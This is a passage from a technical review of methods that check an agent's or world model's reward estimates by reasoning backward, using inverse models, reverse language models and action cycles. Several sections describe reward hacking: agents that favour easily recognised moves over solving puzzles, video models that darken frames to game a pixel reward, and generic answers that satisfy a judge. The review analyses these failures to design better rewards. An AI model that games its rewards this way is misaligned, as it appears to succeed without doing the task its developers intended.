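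Several later systems also judge a step by what comes after it. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model reviews a web agent's run after it ends. For each action, the model considers what happened next, decides whether the action was useful or harmful, and gives a score from −3 to 3 that also depends on how certain it is. An action whose effect the agent immediately undid gets 0. This review produces the reward itself, so there is no earlier estimate to check.

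*MASTER* (2025) is closer to CoREn in this respect. Its language model scores the steps of a possible solution while searching for a good one. If the finished solution fails an evaluation, the system lowers the values of the steps that led to it. CoREn also counts the failure of a list of actions against the actions in it, but it uses a predicted failure.

Checking against later evidence doesn't require a language model as judge. In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes down what it believes about its surroundings before each action, for example that a key is in a box. The reward is the share of these beliefs that the next observation supports. If an observation can't settle a belief, the method holds it until evidence appears, then assigns the credit or blame to the step at which the agent first stated it. An agent trained this way succeeded in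 93.2% of ALFWorld tasks, 20.4 points more than one trained with a common method that uses only the final result. The check compares a forward statement with an observation, so it involves no backward inference. Still, the option to wait for evidence could be added to CoREn, whose model has to answer "possible" or "impossible" even when it lacks the information to decide.

The closest relative may be a reward model for robots that works from images. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a vision-language model to estimate how far one state has advanced toward the goal compared with another. They use it to measure the progress of the current state $s_t$ from both ends of the task:

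$$\Phi_F = h(s_{\text{start}}, s_t), \qquad \Phi_B = 1 + h(s_{\text{goal}}, s_t)$$

The model's estimate $h$ lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative when the second state is further from the goal than the first. The forward estimate $\Phi_F$ counts up from the start, and the backward estimate $\Phi_B$ counts down from the finished task. Ideally they agree. Tan and colleagues say that the estimates tend to diverge in situations unlike the training data, where a policy might otherwise exploit a mistakenly high reward. They therefore calculate a weight from the disagreement:

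$$w = \exp\!\left(-\alpha \left(\frac{|\Phi_B - \Phi_F|}{\bar\Phi + \epsilon}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the average of the two estimates, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the check is. In one set of simulated tasks, $\alpha$ was 20. Estimates of 0.50 and 0.48 then give a weight of about 0.97, while 0.50 and 0.40 give only 0.37. If a state looks 80% complete from the start but 20% complete from the goal, the weight is practically zero and the system keeps its previous progress estimate. The check is stricter early in a task, where 0.10 and 0.08 also give 0.37.

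This method handles disagreement more gradually than CoREn's all-or-nothing filter, and it applies to a single state instead of a whole plan. However, it needs an image of the finished task, and it doesn't recover an action or an earlier state. The two estimates also come from one model that sees both the start and goal images each time, so they may share errors.

In an ablation on three real-world tasks, the full system succeeded 85.0% of the time. The success rate was 65.7% with only the forward estimate, 62.5% with only the backward one, and 70.0% with only a third estimate, which adds up progress step by step. The backward estimate was thus the weakest alone, as the backward check was in CoREn. These results support combining several estimates, but Tan and colleagues didn't test all three together without the weight for disagreement.

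## Can an agent be rewarded when its own backward inference recovers its action?

CoREn uses a backward check to correct scores that a language model has already given, whereas Retrospective World Modeling, a method from Liu and colleagues, makes the result of the check part of the reward. The agent acts, observes the new state, and scores each available action as a possible cause of the change. It earns a little extra reward if the action it took scores higher than every alternative, and loses a little if another action scores higher. Nobody has to label the step, but because the same model chooses the action and scores the possible causes, it may learn to make the two match in ways that don't help the task.

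### From two descriptions to a reward

At each turn the agent, a vision-language model, receives an image and writes a short description of the state. It compares this with its description from the previous turn and scores the possible causes of the change. Then it plans, predicts the next state and chooses an action.

The check therefore applies to observed transitions. The agent also makes a forecast at every turn, but the self-consistency reward doesn't use it. The reward tests whether the agent's two descriptions of events point to the action it took. A mismatch can mean that the action had no effect, that a description was wrong, or that the backward inference failed.

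The reward for the action $a_t$ is

$$r^{\text{self}}_t = \frac{v_t(a_t) - \max_{a \neq a_t} v_t(a)}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

Here $v_t(a)$ is the score for action $a$ as the cause of the change between turns $t$ and $t+1$, and $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the ends of the scoring scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10. The robot opens the microwave, and the next image shows an open door. The model gives "open microwave" 8 and the highest-scoring alternative 5, so the reward is $(8-5)/10 = 0.3$. In another run, the robot pushes the dish against the shut door and nothing changes. The model gives "put dish in microwave" 2 and "wait" 6, so the reward is $(2-6)/10 = -0.4$. An exact inverse model would score these two actions equally, and the reward would be 0. Liu and colleagues use a scale from −5 to 5, which is also ten points wide, so the same gaps give the same rewards.

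The model can't score an action until the result arrives one turn later, when the agent is already choosing its next action. If the reward for opening the door stayed on that later turn, training would credit "put dish in microwave" instead. The method therefore moves each reward back to the turn of the action it scores.

With turn-by-turn credit assignment, a reward strengthens the words written up to that point in the run. The model writes its scores afterward, so it probably has no direct incentive to inflate them. This protection disappears if training adds up all rewards at the end of the run, because every earlier word, including the scores, then shares in the total.

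The self-consistency reward is a small addition to the task reward:

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + \alpha\, r^{\text{self}}_t$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1 in Sokoban and 0.05 in the other environments. The agent receives 10 for solving the task, 0.5 for a correctly formatted answer, and −0.1 for each step. So in Sokoban, the two rewards calculated above would change the total by only +0.03 and −0.04.

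Other researchers train the same kind of inference without rewarding agreement. *EnvRL* (2026) trains an agent to recover the action between two consecutive states as an extra learning objective. *GUI-Shift* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to name the first action between two screenshots. Both train the inference to match the recorded action. The self-consistency reward instead changes which actions the agent chooses, so an agent can get more reward by choosing actions that its inference can easily recover.

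### Results against a forward-only agent

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model with about 3 billion parameters, in four environments. Sokoban is the box-pushing puzzle. In FrozenLake, a player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. In Navigation, the model searches for household objects using first-person images, and in ManiSkill it controls a simulated robot arm. The success rates are averages over three runs on 128 test cases.

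The main comparison is with *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose agent describes the current state and predicts the next one but never reasons backward. The base setting gives rewards only for the task and the answer format. The full setting also assigns credit turn by turn and adds a language-model judge that compares the agent's descriptions and predictions with the true state.

| | VAGEN, base | Retrospective, base | VAGEN, full | Retrospective, full |
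|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Sokoban, larger unseen maps | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Navigation | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| ManiSkill | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| FrozenLake | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The gain is large and appears in every environment, but it shrinks from 20 points to 10 when both agents have dense supervision. The judge and the backward step therefore probably supply some of the same information.

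The overall figure matches the average of nine sub-settings, four of which are ManiSkill tasks, so ManiSkill probably makes up nearly half of it. The ManiSkill task scores are all multiples of one eighth after rounding, which suggests that each task has far fewer than 128 distinct cases. ManiSkill also uses a different reward, with no comparison to a rival. The model has to infer the action's type and coordinates, and it earns 0 if the type is wrong and otherwise earns more the closer the coordinates are. Giving each of the four environments equal weight would raise the gains to about 22 points in the base setting and 14 in the full one, so ManiSkill isn't inflating the result.

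The strength of the baseline is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues report 0.61 and 0.79 for their own agents on Sokoban, compared with 0.41 and 0.52 for the baseline in Liu and colleagues' paper. Wang and colleagues allowed up to three moves per turn and Liu and colleagues allow only one, so the lower numbers may be fair. But one move per turn is also the easiest setting for backward inference, because each change has a single cause.

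The same difference affects the comparison with proprietary models. Liu and colleagues report that their small model outperforms GPT-5, scoring 0.81 to GPT-5's 0.70. But GPT-5's scores on the standard tasks are identical to those in *VAGEN*, so they probably come from the setting with several moves per turn.

*What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also improved results by rewarding an agent when its prediction differs from what it then sees, to make it explore. With the same 3B model, this raised Sokoban success from 0.61 to 0.74 with sparse rewards and from 0.79 to 0.85 with dense ones. An action can earn both this reward and the one for being recoverable. For example, if a robot opens a cupboard and finds something unexpected, its prediction was wrong, but its action is still easy to recover.

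### Did the reward cause the gain?

Liu and colleagues added two things at once. Their agent has to infer what caused the last change, and it may also be rewarded for its answer. Writing out the inference could help the agent plan even without the reward, for instance by making it notice that its last move had failed.

The published description is unclear about whether the base setting included the self-consistency reward. A table of configurations lists only task and format rewards for the base version. If the table is right, the gain from 0.56 to 0.76 came from asking the backward question, without help from the self-consistency reward. However, the experiments that vary this reward have reference results of 0.58 on Sokoban and 0.75 on FrozenLake, the same as the base scores. In the Sokoban experiment, lowering the reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.05 removed nearly all of the gain over VAGEN.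 These results suggest that the base runs included the reward and that it mattered. A run with the backward question and a reward weight of zero would settle the issue.

Liu and colleagues also tested the self-consistency reward without training on it, using it at run time to reject actions that scored below 0.1 or 0.2. This filter raised success by about 5% over VAGEN, but the agent trained on the reward did more than 40% better than the filter. They conclude that the agent has to learn from the reward during training.

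I would be surprised if training didn't help, but a note on the figure suggests that some of the results come from before training. If so, this comparison exaggerates the difference. It is also unclear how the filter works. The reward depends on the state after the action, so a filter that rejects actions in advance would need to use a predicted state. It could then accept false predictions, as could any check that infers the action from a forecast.

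### When agreement becomes too easy

The most informative experiment concerns history leakage, in which the model reads its past action from the context instead of inferring it from the change of state. This can happen in an ordinary conversation because the model's previous answer is still in the context. The table shows success under different restrictions on what the model could see.

| Access to past actions | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
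|---|---|---|
| VAGEN, no backward step | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Full history visible | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 10% of past actions masked | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 20% masked | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50% masked | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| History hidden from the backward question only | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The gain disappeared when the agent could see the full history. Its backward inference could still recover its action, but this carried no information about the action's effect. Masking past actions helped up to a point, but masking half of them also removed information the agent needed for planning. Omitting the history only from the backward question avoids this trade-off.

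This is the best evidence that the inference itself matters. The version with visible history also received an additional reward at each turn, but it did not improve. The 19-point gap on Sokoban is also too large to be explained by the choice of test cases. It could still partly reflect luck in training, since the appendix describes the three runs as repeated evaluations, not repeated training.

The form of the reward also made a large difference on FrozenLake, where Liu and colleagues compared the margin with two alternatives. The simplest, exact matching, gives 1 if the inferred action is the one the agent took and 0 otherwise. Success reached only about 0.30, below VAGEN's 0.43, although the agreement reward quickly rose to nearly its maximum. They attribute the low success partly to the sparse signal and partly to copying from the history. Copying seems the better explanation for the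 high reward. Once almost every action earns a 1, the reward can't help the agent distinguish good actions from bad ones.

The other alternative turns the scores into probabilities and compares the probability of the executed action with a random guess:

$$r^{\text{log}}_t = \log p(a_t) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. This version reached about 0.53. The difficulty is that its penalties are much larger than its rewards. With four actions, a confident match earns at most 1.39. In one worked example, the agent moved right, but the model scored "left" 5 and "right" −5. The logarithmic reward is −8.61, while the margin gives −1. A single confident mistake in the backward inference can therefore cancel six confident matches, even if the action was good. The margin limits the damage because it always lies between −1 and 1.

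The logarithmic version closely resembles a reward that Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives from information theory:

$$r^{\text{emp}}_t = \log q(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $q$ is the inverse model and $\pi$ is the policy. On average, this reward is a lower bound on *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. The reward has no term for progress toward a goal.

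The two formulas differ in what they subtract. Suppose a robot always chooses "wait", and its inverse model has learned this habit. Belikov's reward is 0, because the outcome adds nothing to what the policy already implied. The logarithmic reward is 1.39, because it treats all four actions as equally likely beforehand. The margin doesn't correct for the agent's habits either, so a predictable agent can earn it without affecting its surroundings.

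On Sokoban, giving the agreement reward too much weight (0.50) cut success from 0.58 to 0.29, well below VAGEN's 0.41. The agreement reward leveled off early, and Liu and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which the agent became good at explaining transitions but solved fewer puzzles.

This could happen because, by a rough calculation, easily recognized moves are a more reliable source of reward than success at the start of training. A run has at most four turns, so agreement can earn up to 2 points at a weight of 0.50. Success earns 10 points, but the untrained model solves only 6% of the puzzles, so it averages 0.6 points per run from success. At a weight of 0.1, agreement can earn at most 0.4 points, which is less than that average.

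Belikov describes a similar problem for agents that seek control, which may keep flipping a switch with many settings because the effect is immediate and predictable. A robot in the kitchen could open and close the microwave door all day. Both actions are easy to recover, so each would earn a reward even though the robot never heated the soup. Li and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that learns only to describe the states it visits may describe a dead end perfectly without learning that it should have taken another path.

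Reward designers have a standard protection against this kind of loop. A *potential-based* reward gives each state a value $\Phi$ and rewards only the change:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If opening the door earns a reward, closing it takes the same amount away, apart from discounting. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends this form to arbitrary added rewards and proves that the extension leaves the set of best policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, warns that novelty bonuses without this form can change which policy is best. The self-consistency reward also lacks this form, so it carries the same risk.

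A small weight is probably enough protection in a four-turn puzzle. Over 100 turns, however, a weight of 0.1 would let an agent earn up to 10 points from agreement, before discounting, as much as it gets for success. The weight would have to shrink as tasks get longer, or the reward would need a different form.

An outside judge doesn't remove the problem. Wang and colleagues found that some of their agents learned generic answers that satisfied the language-model judge but showed little understanding of the particular state.

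### How accurate is the backward inference?

Liu and colleagues don't report how often the highest-scoring action was the one the agent took. The average reward curves don't show this, because an agent can raise its reward either by inferring actions better or by choosing more predictable ones. A direct test would be to execute random actions, hide the history, and count how often the model recovers the actions.

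They do report that their agent behaved better. On Sokoban, they measured how often an action changed the state in a useful way rather than, for example, pushing against a wall. The rate stayed above 0.95 for their agent and peaked at about 0.8 for VAGEN.

The printed examples make it doubtful that recovering actions from the descriptions explains all of this. In one FrozenLake run, the agent writes "The player is above the goal", moves down, and then writes the same sentence again. The model gives "down" a score of 5 and the best alternative −1, for a reward of 0.6. But the descriptions give no reason to prefer "down" to "up", since the player could still be above the goal after either move. The score must depend on something else, perhaps the images, the remembered action, or the expectation that the agent would move toward the goal.

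According to the main text, the scoring prompt contains only the two descriptions and the list of actions. The prompts in the appendix instead ask for the scores in the middle of an ordinary turn and tell the model to ignore its previous answer, which doesn't guarantee that it will. The training code may well hide the history even though the printed prompts don't show this, and the difference between 0.39 and 0.58 suggests that something did change.

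The Sokoban example has a similar problem. The player stands below a box, the target is above the box, and the player pushes the box up one square. Afterward, the box is still above the player and the target is still above the box. If a wall had blocked the push, the description would have been the same. The prompt allows only five terms for these positions ("above", "below", "left", "right" and "same"), so the description can fail to show the kind of mistake that motivated the method.

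More detailed descriptions would solve only part of the problem. Sokoban has no "wait" action, so if a wall blocks the upward move and the other three directions are free, an unchanged picture can only mean that the agent tried to go up. A perfect inverse model would recover this failed move, and the check would reward it. The check tests whether an action is recognizable, and recognizable actions are often but not always effective.

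Liu and colleagues also note that if an agent makes several moves before it sees the next image, different sequences can lead to the same place. For example, going right and then down can end on the same square as going down and then right. If the agent took one route and the model infers the other, the reward penalizes a correct action. The researchers suggest that future versions accept every sequence that could have produced the change. They add that random events create the same kind of ambiguity.

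Accepting several sequences wouldn't help when an action's effect appears only later. Belikov gives an example with two choices, each 0 or 1. Nothing visible follows the first choice, and the final observation shows only whether the two choices differed. If both are random, neither can be recovered on its own, so a check on single steps would reward neither, even though together they fully determine the result.

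The last limit is memory. Training on images over many turns uses a great deal of it, and Liu and colleagues say that very long tasks can need more than their hardware has. They capped their runs at four turns, so the method has not been tested on the long tasks for which a reward at every step would be most useful.

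## What changes when a separate model works backward?

In Liu and colleagues' method, one model chooses the action, describes the result and infers the cause, so a single misunderstanding of the scene can affect all three. A separate checker might not share that misunderstanding. Suppose a forward model wrongly predicts success on 10% of steps and an inverse model misjudges 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail on only 1% of steps, but if the mistakes have the same cause, they may both fail on the same 10%. The check would then catch none of the forward model's false predictions of success.

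Whether the two models make related mistakes depends largely on how they were trained. An inverse model trained on labeled examples of each action, including failures, is less likely to share the optimistic bias of a forward model trained mostly on successes. In *Self-Improving World Models via Asymmetric Forward-Inverse Consistency*, part of the checking system is trained on large video collections rather than the action-labeled data that a forward model needs. But if both models learned from the same recordings, they may have the same gaps.

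### Recovering keypresses from generated video

A video world model is a forward model that predicts images. For the game Minecraft, it takes one frame and a list of keypresses and mouse movements, and generates the frames that should follow. Those frames can look convincing without matching the player's inputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training* (Ye, He and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) addresses this with a method called RLIR, which trains the video model using rewards from an inverse model.

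The video model generates several versions of a 16-frame clip from the same first frame and the same actions. The inverse model then infers the actions from each clip, and the reward is the share it gets right:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat a_i = a_i\big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the action given to the video model and $\hat a_i$ is the one the inverse model infers. Training raises the probability of the versions that scored above their group's average. Nobody has to label the clips, and about 1,000 training samples were enough.

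The inverse model comes from an earlier project, VPT, whose researchers trained it on about 2,000 hours of gameplay. It learned from real footage, so it couldn't have picked up the video model's mistakes. It is also sensitive to small flaws. When Ye and colleagues erased the cracks from a tree trunk that a player was chopping, the inverse model inferred "attack, back" instead of "attack". The two models aren't fully separate, though, because the video model's training clips also come from the VPT dataset.

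Ye and colleagues measured action following with the F1 score, which combines the share of inferred actions that are correct with the share of true actions that the inverse model finds. They tested two kinds of video model. MineWorld generates frames piece by piece, as a language model generates text, and NFD is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it.

| Video model | F1 before | F1 after |
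|---|---|---|
| MineWorld, 300M parameters | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| MineWorld, 700M | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| MineWorld, 1.2B | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| NFD, 310M | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| NFD, 774M | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Real footage | 0.87 | |

The inverse model scores 0.87 on real footage, where the video matches the actions by definition, so the remaining 0.13 is the inverse model's own error. Ye and colleagues treat 0.87 as the upper limit for their method. Training closed about two-thirds of the gap between the 700M MineWorld model's initial score and that limit.

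A perfect simulator would score 0.87, but a less realistic model could score higher. Real players make small movements that are hard to read from the screen, and a video model could raise its score by learning to exaggerate them. Near 0.87, a higher score is therefore weak evidence of a better model, and a score above 0.87 should be a warning.

Ye and colleagues also trained the same models with two other rewards. The first, a pixel reward from *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), measures how closely the generated frames match the real ones. The second, a preference reward called VideoAlign, rates videos using a model trained on 180,000 human preference labels. For the 700M MineWorld model, the pixel reward raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.71 and the preference reward raised it to 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the inverse reward. For NFD, neither alternative improved on the starting score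 of 0.77. The video model also learned to exploit the pixel reward by darkening its frames, because some of the training footage was dark. Darkening gains little reward from an inverse model, which mostly ignores overall brightness.

### One inverse model for training and grading

The comparison favors the inverse reward because the F1 score also depends on an inverse model, apparently the same one. Ye and colleagues refer to only one inverse model, and its error on real footage can limit both training and evaluation only if both use it. The rise from 0.70 to 0.81 therefore shows that this inverse model recovered the actions more accurately from the generated videos. The videos may also have become more faithful to the actions, but the F1 score alone can't establish that.

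Other measurements suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos without using the inverse model, fell from 231 to 207 for the 700M MineWorld model (lower is better). For NFD it fell only from 184 to 180, and the preference reward did almost as well, at 181. Human raters, who had the real footage for reference, also preferred the new videos for both action following and visual quality. This is the most direct check on the actions, but it covered only ten videos. A second inverse model with different training data could have graded the whole test set.

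The choice of training data is a bigger problem for using this method on reward estimates. Ye and colleagues removed static scenes and frames with open menus because the inverse model can't handle them. Suppose a Minecraft player holds "forward" while facing a wall. A correct video shows no movement, so the inverse model would probably infer that the player pressed nothing, and the correct video would lose reward. A video in which the player walks through the wall would get full reward. Removing static scenes avoids many such cases, but a check on reward estimates needs to handle blocked actions, such as pushing a dish against a shut microwave door.

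*WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker that is less closely related to the model it checks. A video model generates a walk through a scene, and a general-purpose 3D model estimates how the camera moved. The method converts this path into actions such as "forward" or "turn left" and compares them with the requested actions. Because the apparent size of a movement varies between scenes, the method tries five thresholds for what counts as movement and accepts a match under any of them. A small drift could therefore pass as either walking or standing still.

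WorldCompass adds a second reward for visual quality, and its experiments support this choice. The table gives results for 381-frame videos with combined actions, such as moving and turning at once.

| Reward | Action accuracy | Visual quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.7% | −0.33 |
| Actions only | 36.4% | −2.67 |
| Visual quality only | 11.5% | 1.01 |
| Both | 54.8% | 0.73 |

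With only the action reward, the images deteriorated badly and training often collapsed, so even action accuracy was lower than with both rewards. With only the quality reward, the model produced attractive videos in which little moved. The Minecraft experiments used an action reward alone without these problems. Perhaps the Minecraft inverse model penalizes visual flaws that don't affect a 3D model's estimate of camera movement, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

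### Reconstructing the prompt from the answer

For text, a separate backward model can be a reverse language model, which predicts each word from the words after it instead of the words before it. Given an answer, this model can estimate how probable the original question is. If the answer ignores part of the question, that part should be harder to reconstruct.

*LEDOM* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts for 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The forward model gave its highest rating to an answer of 140 minutes, which wrongly resumed the download where it had stopped and added a second restart. The reverse model helped select the correct answer of 160 minutes, which included the full second download.

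Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, had earlier used this idea to choose among several answers to general requests. They tested the chosen answers on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. Answers chosen using the reverse model's scores won 32.4% of comparisons, compared with 27.1% when the model that wrote the answers scored them and 24.3% when the scores came from a separate forward model trained on the same text as the reverse model.

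Using a separate model didn't help by itself, since the separate forward model chose worse answers than the original model did. The improvement came when the separate model worked backward instead. The comparison isn't clean, because the model that wrote the answers may be more capable, but it suggests that a second model's check is useful only if it tests something different.

LEDOM is a family of reverse language models trained on 435 billion tokens. Yin and colleagues combine its score with the forward model's probability in what they call the reverse reward:

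$$R(x,y) = P_F(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\; P_B(x \mid y)^{\lambda}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $P_F$ is the forward model's probability, and $P_B$ is the reverse model's. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the backward score counts. If both models had exact probabilities, Bayes' rule would turn this into

$$\log R(x,y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \log P(y) + \text{constant}$$

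The term $P(y)$ is the probability of the answer without any prompt, so the formula penalizes generic answers. Suppose a stock answer and a specific answer each have probability 0.02 given the prompt. Without the prompt, the stock answer has probability 0.01 and the specific one has probability 0.0001. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the specific answer scores ten times higher.

The second formula also shows that a perfect forward model could calculate a perfect reverse model's score by rating the answer twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Any further benefit from a separate reverse model must come from real models being imperfect in different ways.

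The reverse reward can score finished answers or individual steps. In the step-level version, the forward model writes three possible next steps for each of four partial solutions. The formula scores all twelve results, the four best are kept, and the process repeats. The table shows the percentage of math problems solved, first by the forward model alone (taking its most probable word each time) and then with the reverse reward.

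| Forward model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, whole answers | 42.0 → 43.6 | 81.8 → 84.1 | 10.0 → 13.3 | 12.5 → 27.5 |
| QwenMath, whole answers | 78.0 → 80.8 | 95.6 → 96.1 | 16.7 → 23.3 | 55.0 → 57.5 |
| OpenMath2, whole answers | 64.0 → 65.0 | 89.8 → 91.0 | 10.0 → 16.7 | 40.0 → 40.0 |
| OpenMath2, step by step | 64.0 → 65.4 | 89.8 → 91.8 | 10.0 → 6.7 | 40.0 → 42.5 |

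Most of the gains are small, and the larger ones come from the shortest tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so QwenMath's improvement there is two more correct answers. Yin and colleagues attribute the step-level loss on AIME to the early removal of partly correct solutions. That could well happen, but the loss is only one problem.

The reverse reward did better than picking a candidate at random. On MATH-500, a random choice among QwenMath's answers was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the reverse reward. The table doesn't include ranking by the forward probability alone, which is the same formula with $\lambda = 0$, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning backward. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with trained reward models.

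LEDOM is a fairly independent checker of DeepSeekMath and QwenMath, which came from other developers. It is less independent of OpenMath2 because both models were trained on data from OpenMathInstruct-2, a dataset that OpenMath2's developers released. Yin and colleagues trained LEDOM on 100,000 examples from that dataset before using it to score math.

Neither paper uses the backward score to train the model that writes the answers, and Yerram and colleagues leave this to future work. Training on the score would create an opportunity for reward hacking, because the model could learn to copy the prompt into its answer to make the prompt easy to reconstruct. The model can't learn to do this when the score is only used to rank answers it has already written.

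### Undoing the actions

Inverse models and reverse language models can both be wrong. *WorldCycle* (Gu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a check whose correct answer is known in advance. A video model carries out a sequence of actions and then the opposite actions in reverse order. For example, if the camera turns right, moves forward, moves backward and turns left, it should return to its first view.

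The intermediate views should match too. With $m$ actions in each direction, the view after $i$ actions should be the same as the view after $2m-i$ actions. The reward averages over all these pairs:

$$R_{\text{spatial}} = \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=0}^{m}\exp\!\big[-\alpha\, d(o_i, o_{2m-i})\big]$$

Here $o_i$ is the frame after $i$ actions. To calculate the distance $d$, a point-tracking program finds the same points in both frames and measures how far they shifted, relative to the image size. A perfect match contributes 1, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the contribution falls as the views drift apart. Comparing every pair shows where the drift began, which comparing only the first and last frames couldn't do.

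For a second reward, Gu and colleagues repeat the cycle up to eight times and compare each repetition with the first. They add this reward only after 300 training steps, because comparing repetitions is of little use until a single cycle roughly returns to its starting point. They also vary the length of the cycles so that the model can't just memorize when to turn back.

A model that ignores every action and produces a still image passes this test perfectly, because all the frames match. Gu and colleagues therefore add the action and visual-quality rewards from WorldCompass. The action reward has the largest weight, 2.0 compared with 1.0 for the cycle reward, so the complete training method still relies on an inverse model even though the cycle test doesn't need one.

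The main result is for composite actions, such as moving forward while turning, which the original video model handled badly. Accuracy on these rose from 0.136 to 0.553. Gu and colleagues report an 11% improvement over WorldCompass, which would put WorldCompass at about 0.50 without any cycle reward, so most of the gain probably isn't due to the cycles. They also measure accuracy with WorldCompass's own evaluator, so training and grading again use the same kind of action score.

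The evidence that cycles help is stronger for the drift they were meant to reduce. On short videos with simple actions, the average distance between matching views on the way out and back was 44% lower than with WorldCompass, and the distance between the first and last views was 32% lower. Gu and colleagues measured these distances with a different image-matching program from the one in the reward, which makes it less likely that training had merely exploited the quirks of one program.

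Their results for long videos are harder to interpret. With simple actions, WorldCycle's accuracy falls from 0.878 at 253 frames to 0.095 at 381. Gu and colleagues report 0.073 for the original video model at 381 frames, while the same model scored about 0.64 in the WorldCompass experiments. The test sequences differ, but the drop is so sudden that the evaluator may no longer work on these videos.

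WorldCycle's exact test applies only to actions that can be undone. Gu and colleagues list object deformation, contact between objects and lasting changes of state as cases it can't currently handle. In the kitchen, closing the microwave undoes opening it, but no action on the robot's list makes the hot soup cold again. Even movements may not cancel out. If a wall blocks the robot from moving forward and it then moves backward, it ends up behind its starting point, so the test would penalize a correct simulation.

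A false prediction can also return to its starting point. A forward model might predict that the dish passes through the shut microwave door and then comes back out the same way. The final state would exactly match the first, although both steps are impossible. Cycle-World, a related system that Gu and colleagues discuss, uses a reverse model instead of opposite actions. The reverse model reconstructs the previous stretch of video from the current one, which is close to inferring what must have been true before.

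### What carries over to language-model rewards

A separate inverse model would be easy to train for a text environment such as ALFWorld, because every recorded run is a list of labeled transitions. The recordings should include many failed actions, which the Minecraft training data largely left out. One could then measure the inverse model's accuracy on real transitions, as Ye and colleagues did with real footage, before using it to judge reward estimates.

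RLIR, however, checks whether a video shows the requested action, while a reward estimate depends on whether the action really has the predicted effect. Even a completely independent inverse model would therefore need the observed outcome to catch a prediction that a dish passes through a shut door.

A reverse language model could test whether a predicted outcome fits the task. It should have more trouble reconstructing the instruction "heat the soup" from "the soup is in the microwave, still cold" than from "the soup is hot". This test might reveal that a state received a high reward despite leaving out part of the goal. It wouldn't show whether the agent can reach that state, and Yin and colleagues warn that reverse models struggle with sequential decisions, which agents have to make.

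Cycles of actions that return to the starting state could test the rewards themselves. If a robot opens the microwave and closes it again, the kitchen is back where it started, so a model's estimate of the chance of success should return to its original value, as long as there is no limit on steps. If the estimate rises after both actions, the model's estimates are inconsistent. This check doesn't need an inverse model, but many of the actions that matter most in household tasks, such as heating, washing and slicing, have no opposite to complete the cycle.

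These experiments trained video models or ranked written answers, and none checked a language model's reward estimates for an agent's steps. They also don't show how much a checker's independence helps. A direct test would take one fixed set of reward estimates, some of them known to be wrong, and give several checkers the same backward question about each estimate. The checkers could be the original model in a new conversation, a language model from another developer, and an inverse model trained on recorded runs. If the original model missed many errors that the others caught, at similar false-alarm rates, that would be good evidence for using a separate checker.

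## Which errors does the check catch, and which does it miss?

Even a fully independent checker can only catch an error that changes the action it infers from the outcome. If a robot reaches for a dish and misses, the dish stays on the counter, so an inverse model is unlikely to infer "pick up dish". But if the robot picks up a vase and the scorer rates this as progress toward hot soup, the inverse model will correctly infer "pick up vase", and the check will miss the scoring error.

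The table applies this reasoning to the microwave task. "Experiment" means researchers tried a backward question on this kind of error. "Indirect experiment" means a result is relevant to the entry but doesn't test it. "Argument" means the entry is based only on reasoning about how the check works.

| Result | Error or situation | Example | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | Invented effect | The model predicts that the robot picks up the dish, but the gripper closes on air. | The observed scene hasn't changed, which fits "wait" better than "pick up dish". | Argument, indirect experiment (vision-language agent) |
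| Caught | Ignored precondition | The model gives a high reward for putting the dish in while the door is shut. | The claimed result requires an open door, and the record shows a shut one. | Argument |
| Caught | Steps in the wrong order | The plan starts the microwave before putting the dish in. | The soup can only get hot if the dish is inside before heating starts. | Argument |
| Caught | Prediction fits another action | After "close microwave", the predicted scene shows the dish back in the robot's hand. | The inverse model answers "take dish out". | Experiment (video) |
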